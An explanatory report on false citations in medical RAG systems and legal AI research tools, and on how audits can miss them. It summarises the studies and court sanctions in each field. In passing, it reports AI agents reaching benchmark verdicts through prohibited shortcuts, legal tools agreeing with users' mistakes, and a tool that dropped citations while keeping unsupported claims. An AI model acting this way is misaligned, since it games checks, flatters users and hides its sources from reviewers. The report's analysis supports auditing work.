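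### Evidence about the wrong drug

In the July 2026 preprint *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim studied the drug A error, in which an answer presents clinical evidence about one drug or disease as evidence about another. They tested 13 models under controlled conditions. In the conditions most likely to provoke the error, models made it in 8% to 87% of cases. Models with extra medical training made it in up to 86.7% of cases, so the extra training did not protect them.

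Those conditions were adversarial, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues also examined a deployed RAG system using 740 drug-disease pairs. Its error rate was 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. Other systems could have quite different rates, but the higher rate for new drugs is worrying because doctors have less experience of their own to check the answer against.

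Caruzzo and colleagues argue that such answers can pass every automated check for fabricated content, support and citation, because each statement comes from a real document. This depends on whether the checker adds a missing drug name back into the claim before checking it. Their own method tests whether the evidence applies to the drug or disease in the question. They estimate from human labels that 97.0% of its flags were right and that it caught 98.7% of the errors.

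In another experiment, they removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs or diseases from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug or disease, but made up content instead. Removing passage 2 from the collection would therefore not be enough to repair the system, because it also has to abstain when it has no evidence about drug A.

### Correct answers with poor evidence

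An audit that checks only whether medical advice is correct can miss most problems with the evidence. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), the largest expert evaluation here, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with and without retrieval on 100 patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts judged the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

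The retriever supplied 16 passages per question, of which about 22% were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none were. GPT-4o cited on average 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. Yet 95.2% of the statements that cited irrelevant passages were true, compared with 97.1% of those that cited relevant ones. A reviewer who looked only for false statements would have flagged few of the statements that cited irrelevant passages. The gap was larger for Llama, whose figures were 85.5% and 93.8%.

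The experts judged each passage's relevance against the essential points of a reference answer, not against the sentence that cited it, so these figures are not rates of false attribution. A passage about a side effect might count as irrelevant because the reference answer did not mention that side effect, even if the passage fully supported the model's sentence. A passage judged relevant might also be cited for a claim it does not contain.

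Kim and colleagues, who tested two models that are now old, also found references that were not among the retrieved passages. These made up 37.8% of Llama's references, and the researchers could not verify 77.2% of them. That is about 29% of everything Llama cited, compared with just over 1% for GPT-4o. Retrieval did not make the answers more accurate either. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors was 68.0% without retrieval and about six percentage points lower with it.

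Liang, Sheffield and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health found a similar gap in a task closer to auditing (*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, 2026). Researchers who combine the results of clinical trials first judge each trial's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. Liang and colleagues gave reports of 97 trials to GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, and asked the models to answer a standard set of questions about each trial and explain their answers. Software then searched the report for the five most relevant extracts, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported each answer.

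The models agreed with human reviewers in 90% to 98% of cases when the categories of judgement were merged into two, but in only 42% to 71% when the exact categories were used. The extracts supported only 60% to 65% of the answers. GPT-5's overall judgements all matched the human ones under the merged categories, but the extracts supported only 64.3% of its answers.

However, software found the extracts in this study after the models had answered, and the models cited no passages themselves. An answer could therefore fail because the search missed the evidence. Some answers, such as that a report gave no information about a step in the trial, may also have been hard to support with a quotation. GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models under test. The results are better evidence that accuracy and support can diverge than of how often the models would have given a false citation.

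Checking the quality of sources doesn't catch false attribution either. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, asked nine chatbots six questions about surgery, with and without a request for references, and clinicians assessed the 1,249 references. Five chatbots gave no fabricated or irrelevant references, while 34% of Grok 3's were fabricated or irrelevant. But Sidhu and colleagues did not test whether the sources supported the chatbots' statements. A reputable guideline on one drug could score highly on source quality even if it were cited for a claim about a different drug.

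An answer can also include too many references for even a careful reader to check. When asked for references, Perplexity's research mode supplied an average of 46 per answer. At one minute each, checking them would take 46 minutes.

### How an incident review could go wrong

In the invented example, suppose patients with kidney disease need the full dose of drug A. A doctor follows the system's advice to halve it, and the patient becomes seriously ill from undertreatment. The hospital's record contains the doctor's order and the system's answer, "Halve the dose of drug A [2]".

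A hurried reviewer confirms that passage 2 exists, comes from a current guideline and gives doses for kidney disease. The reviewer concludes that the doctor followed published guidance. The hospital may then treat the illness as an unavoidable complication, or write to the guideline's publisher about an error that isn't in the guideline. Nobody changes the system, so it can give the same advice for the next patient.

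A more careful reviewer reads passage 2 and sees that it is about drug B. The reviewer now knows that the citation is false but not why the system gave the advice. Several causes are possible, and more than one can apply.

| Possible cause | How the hospital could test it | What it would need to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The collection had no kidney dose for drug A | Search the whole collection | Add the guidance, and make the system abstain when evidence is missing |
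| The retriever missed the right passage | Compare the retrieved passages with the collection | The search |
| The model applied drug B's advice to drug A | Change the dose in passage 2 and ask again | The matching of drugs to evidence |
| The model recalled the advice from memory | Run the same test, and see whether the old dose persists | The model's use of its passages |
| Software attached passage 2 after the model had written | Compare the first draft with the final answer | The correction step |

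The test with an altered dose works only if the hospital can recreate the original conditions, which requires the exact question and instructions, the retrieved passages and the same version of the model. If the hospital kept only the answer and the citation, it may never be able to tell the third cause from the fourth. Even if the records are complete, the model may answer differently on a second run, so the hospital would have to repeat the test.

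The hospital could use an AI agent for part of this work, but these agents have the same weakness as the systems they review. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 retrospective questions about patients, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The cases came from a database of de-identified hospital records. The agents had to search the records, cite evidence and answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate".

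The systems gave the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When Chatrath and colleagues counted only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. For the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved a shortcut. All 16 systems also erred more by giving definite verdicts on indeterminate cases than by abstaining on clear ones. A hospital that accepted the agent's verdict without examining its evidence would miss both shortcuts and false citations, which are separate problems.

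Incident reviews also cover an unrepresentative sample of false citations, because they usually begin after something has gone wrong. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, most of GPT-4o's statements with irrelevant citations were true, and a true statement is less likely to lead to an incident. A hospital that relied only on incidents could therefore conclude that its system's citations were sound. Random spot checks would give a better estimate of how often they are false.

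### Has a false attribution harmed a patient?

None of these studies followed a false citation through a treatment decision to its effect on a patient. Sidhu and colleagues reasonably describe hallucinated references as a risk to patient safety, but they assessed references, not patients' health. Researchers have not yet shown that a false attribution caused a measured injury.

Showing that a false citation caused an injury would require evidence that the doctor relied on the answer, that the treatment changed as a result and that the change caused the injury. It would also require a comparison with the same advice given without a citation. If the doctor would have halved the dose anyway, the injury came from the unsupported advice, not the citation. Ding and colleagues found that answers with random citations were trusted only slightly more than answers with none, so it would be wrong to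 assume that the citation changed the doctor's decision.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a review that stops after confirming that passage 2 exists would record a complication or a guideline problem without counting the false attribution.

### Other safeguards

Doctors don't depend on citations alone. They also have their training and the official drug label, and a pharmacist may check the prescription before the patient receives it. In several of the FDA's examples, a professional is expected to review, revise and finalise the software's output. In the drug A case, a pharmacist who looked up the label would probably notice the wrong dose, whatever the system had cited.

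This is a strong reply for familiar drugs, but it depends on the safeguards being independent. If the doctor misses half of such errors, the pharmacist misses a fifth, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 10% get past both. If the pharmacist accepts every order that comes with a guideline citation, half get through. The doctor's knowledge is also likely to help least with recently approved drugs, for which Caruzzo and colleagues found the higher error rate.

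Other safeguards are also better at protecting the patient than at exposing false citations. A pharmacist who restores the full dose prevents the injury, but the false citation stays in the system's records. Unless the pharmacist reports it, the hospital has no reason to examine the system before the system gives another doctor the same advice.

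## What does a false citation do to an audit in law?

A false citation can pass a legal audit if the reviewer only confirms that the cited case exists. In law, unlike in medicine, an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, and a judge may read the cases too. They catch some false citations, but nobody knows what share. In the most detailed independent test of commercial legal research tools, which dates from 2024, the tools gave false or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of queries.

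### What a lawyer asserts by citing a case

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a cited authority must not only exist but also support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common mistakes with the checks that catch them. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court records. The table expands her list. Its example of an invented case comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Its examples from Westlaw and Lexis, the two dominant legal research services in the US, come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025).

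| What the lawyer asserts | How it can fail | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | ChatGPT invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | A database lookup |
| The case contains the quoted words | The quotation appears nowhere in the decision | Comparing the quotation with the full text |
| The court decided the point | A Westlaw tool cited *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held | Reading the case |
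| The case applies to this question | Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines | Reading the case, with some knowledge of the law |
| The case is still good law | Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches that a later case had overturned | A citator, which records how later courts treated a case |

Citing a tax court case for a bankruptcy deadline is the same mistake as citing passage 2 for drug A. An overturned case is a different problem, because its text may fully support a claim that is no longer the law. An auditor who reads only that case may miss the problem, since the decision that overturned it is a separate document.

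A citator can miss outdated law too. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion regulation with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that described the old standard. No court had overturned that case, so the citator showed a positive symbol beside it.

### The Stanford test of Westlaw and Lexis

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three RAG products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. They registered their questions in March 2024, before testing, and ran them between March and May. The 202 questions fell into four groups:

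- 80 general research questions, some from practice bar exams;
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the jurisdiction or date;
- 22 questions with a false premise;
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

People with legal expertise graded every answer, first for correctness and then, if correct, for whether its citations supported it. A correct answer is "misgrounded" if it misinterprets a source it cites for a key point or if that source doesn't apply. The table shows the grades for possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

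| Answer | Grade | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

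A further grader, who had not seen the original grades, agreed with the overall result for 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% | Nearly half |

The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

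These percentages combine misgrounded answers with incorrect ones, so they are not rates of false attribution. An incorrect answer may not carry a false citation. "Misgrounded" also covers answers that cite cases later courts had overturned, and the text of those cases may still match the tool's answer.

Longer answers also had more chances to contain an error, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis's. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same error rate per word, its rate in the last column would have risen from 21% to about 31%. Length could therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the gap between the two tools.

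The graders also compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved and listed likely causes of the hallucinations. An answer could have several causes listed.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

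Lexis+ AI more often failed to find the right source, while Westlaw more often misread one that looked relevant. For instance, Westlaw's tool claimed that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's operator.

Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw sometimes repeated a point from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw's citator had marked as bad law. If so, the tool omitted the citation but kept the claim, which hid the source of the statements most likely to be wrong.

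### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides written by lawyers rather than cases and statutes. A company spokesperson told Law360 that this was "not its intended use" (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). This is a fair objection to the finding that the product had low accuracy. Thomson Reuters later gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal tools.

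Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never asked. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions were not a sample of ordinary use, because they chose difficult ones to test the claim that RAG had solved hallucination. The study is therefore good evidence against that claim, but it doesn't show how often a typical lawyer would get a wrong answer. The company's 90% figure is harder to assess because it comes from internal tests.

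LexisNexis also cited internal data showing a much lower rate, and told Legal Dive that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April 2024. It defended its advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by saying that users can open each linked source. This promises only that the source exists, so it may still not support the claim.

### Has anyone tested newer tools?

The products in the Stanford study are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that, after the study, LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and CoCounsel came to Westlaw that August. No independent test of either product with published error rates seems to be available yet.

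The closest later evaluation is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). It collected answers to 200 legal research questions in July 2025 from ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. For "authoritativeness", which measures whether relevant and valid sources support the answer, the legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT. All four products beat the lawyers on both measures, which suggests that people working without AI also cite imperfectly. But the authoritativeness score covers all the sources for an answer together, so a good score could still hide one false citation among several sound ones.

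The choice of products may also make the field look better than it is. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing.

There is less evidence from users. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who said in an interview that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. This describes false attribution exactly, but it is only one lawyer's experience.

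It is also unclear whether newer models have fixed the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which citation hallucinations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so their results don't form a trend.

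### What court decisions record

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It grew from 1,455 cases in May 2026 to more than 2,000 by November. More than 800 of those involved licensed lawyers. Charlotin separates invented authorities from false quotations and from real authorities that a party misrepresented. The table gives his counts for four US cases.

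| Case | Invented cases | False quotations | Misrepresented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Matter of Matos* | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett* | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Charlotin's database, even *Mata*, the best-known example of invented cases, has seven entries for misrepresentation. For *Matos*, where a New York court publicly censured a lawyer, Charlotin records no invented cases. These four entries are illustrations, not a sample. Nobody seems to have published totals by type of error. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the database's US entries by party and tool, but not that way.

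The database can't yield an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many false citations went unchallenged. It also includes warnings and some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A rising count could reflect more AI use, more checking by courts, or more readers sending in cases.

The recorded mix of errors is probably misleading too, because invented cases are easier to find than misrepresented ones. Suppose 1,000 filings cite an invented case and another 1,000 misrepresent a real one. If courts notice half of the first group and 5% of the second, the database would record 500 filings with invented cases and 50 with misrepresented ones, although the two faults are equally common.

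For the same reason, the data can't show which tools are safest. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, uses the database to suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable than chatbots. But by Vaquill's count, 466 of 587 US entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and the database doesn't record how often lawyers use each tool without trouble.

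### Two briefs with real cases

In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over a motion to exclude evidence in a personal injury case. The judge had found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. According to The Straits Times, a law clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in an earlier draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the brief, to correct the errors, and then filed the result without reviewing it.

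The decisions were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the false quotations. Comparing each quotation with the decision's text would have, though it would not have caught a genuine quotation used misleadingly. The judge still granted part of the motion, so the false quotations did not mean that the whole argument was wrong.

A Maryland case shows that checking sources during research may not be enough. A federal judge ordered two law partners to explain "rampant citation issues" in several briefs with inaccurate quotations. According to the lawyers' account in The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, they researched the cases in Westlaw and then edited the briefs with a closed AI system, which introduced the errors.

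If that account is right, an auditor who examined only the research would have found nothing wrong, and one who saw only the finished briefs might have blamed Westlaw. An auditor would have needed the drafts from before and after the edit to find the cause.

### The lawyer's duty to verify

US lawyers can't pass this responsibility to a research tool. Most states have adopted versions of the American Bar Association's model rules, which require competence (Rule 1.1) and reasonable supervision of non-lawyers' work (Rule 5.3). In federal civil cases, Rule 11 makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, the court imposed $6,000 in sanctions after finding that the lawyers had broken Rule 11. Charlotin lists Westlaw's AI and several general chatbots among the tools they used.

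Vaquill reports that under the association's Formal Opinion 512, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. California's State Bar has proposed a more explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. The scope of that duty would depend largely on the meaning of "accurate", because a lawyer could copy a case's name, date and page correctly and still cite it for something it doesn't say.

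According to Vaquill, an Oregon federal court held in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that deleting invented cases while leaving the statements of law they were cited to support was not a correction. Software that removes a false citation but keeps the claim does much the same thing.

Lawyers who use a specialist legal tool still have a duty to check what it tells them. *Commit or Abstain?* describes filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. The person who wrote them admitted to using propositions from a Westlaw AI tool that they had not checked. Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either check every proposition by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool saves, or neglect their duties. Although Dahn ran Westlaw's product management, he largely agrees about the checking in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), where he writes that lawyers would need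 to check every answer even with a 1% error rate.

### Is a real case harder to catch than an invented one?

A real case cited for the wrong point takes more work to catch than a made-up one because software can't detect the error by searching for the case's name. CourtListener's lookup service can compare all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection, but Hicks states that it doesn't check whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. A reader has to find the relevant part of the decision, separate the court's ruling from the parties' arguments, and compare that ruling with the claim in the brief.

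Suppose a brief cites 40 cases and each takes 15 minutes to read carefully. Software might look up all 40 in a minute, while reading them would take ten hours. A reviewer with two hours could read eight, and would have a 20% chance of finding a single false citation placed at random. Some vendors are developing tools that also judge whether a case supports the claim, but these tools make the errors described for entailment checkers.

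Dahn, by contrast, considers the risk low when an answer is correct but a reference doesn't support it, because researchers will notice when they read the cited law. The same reasoning applies in court, where opposing counsel and the judge can read the authorities, as the Louisiana judge did to find the false quotations. The founder of CiteSentinel, a citation-checking product, told The Daily Record that lawyers had almost unanimously said they didn't need it for their own briefs but would use it on their opponents'.

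This reply is strong for the central cases in a well-funded dispute, since each side has to answer the other's main authorities. It is weaker for minor citations and for disputes in which one side can't afford a lawyer. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries, and they may struggle to find mistakes in both their own briefs and their opponents'.

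Opposing lawyers can also share the same bad habits. In a 2026 Mississippi case, a federal judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides for AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. If the lawyers had instead cited real cases for points those cases didn't support, both briefs would have passed a check that the cases exist.

Much legal work never reaches a court. A company may sign a contract or drop a claim because of a memo that cites a real case for the wrong rule. No judge or opponent reads that memo unless a dispute follows, so the lawyer who wrote it may be the only person who could have caught the error.
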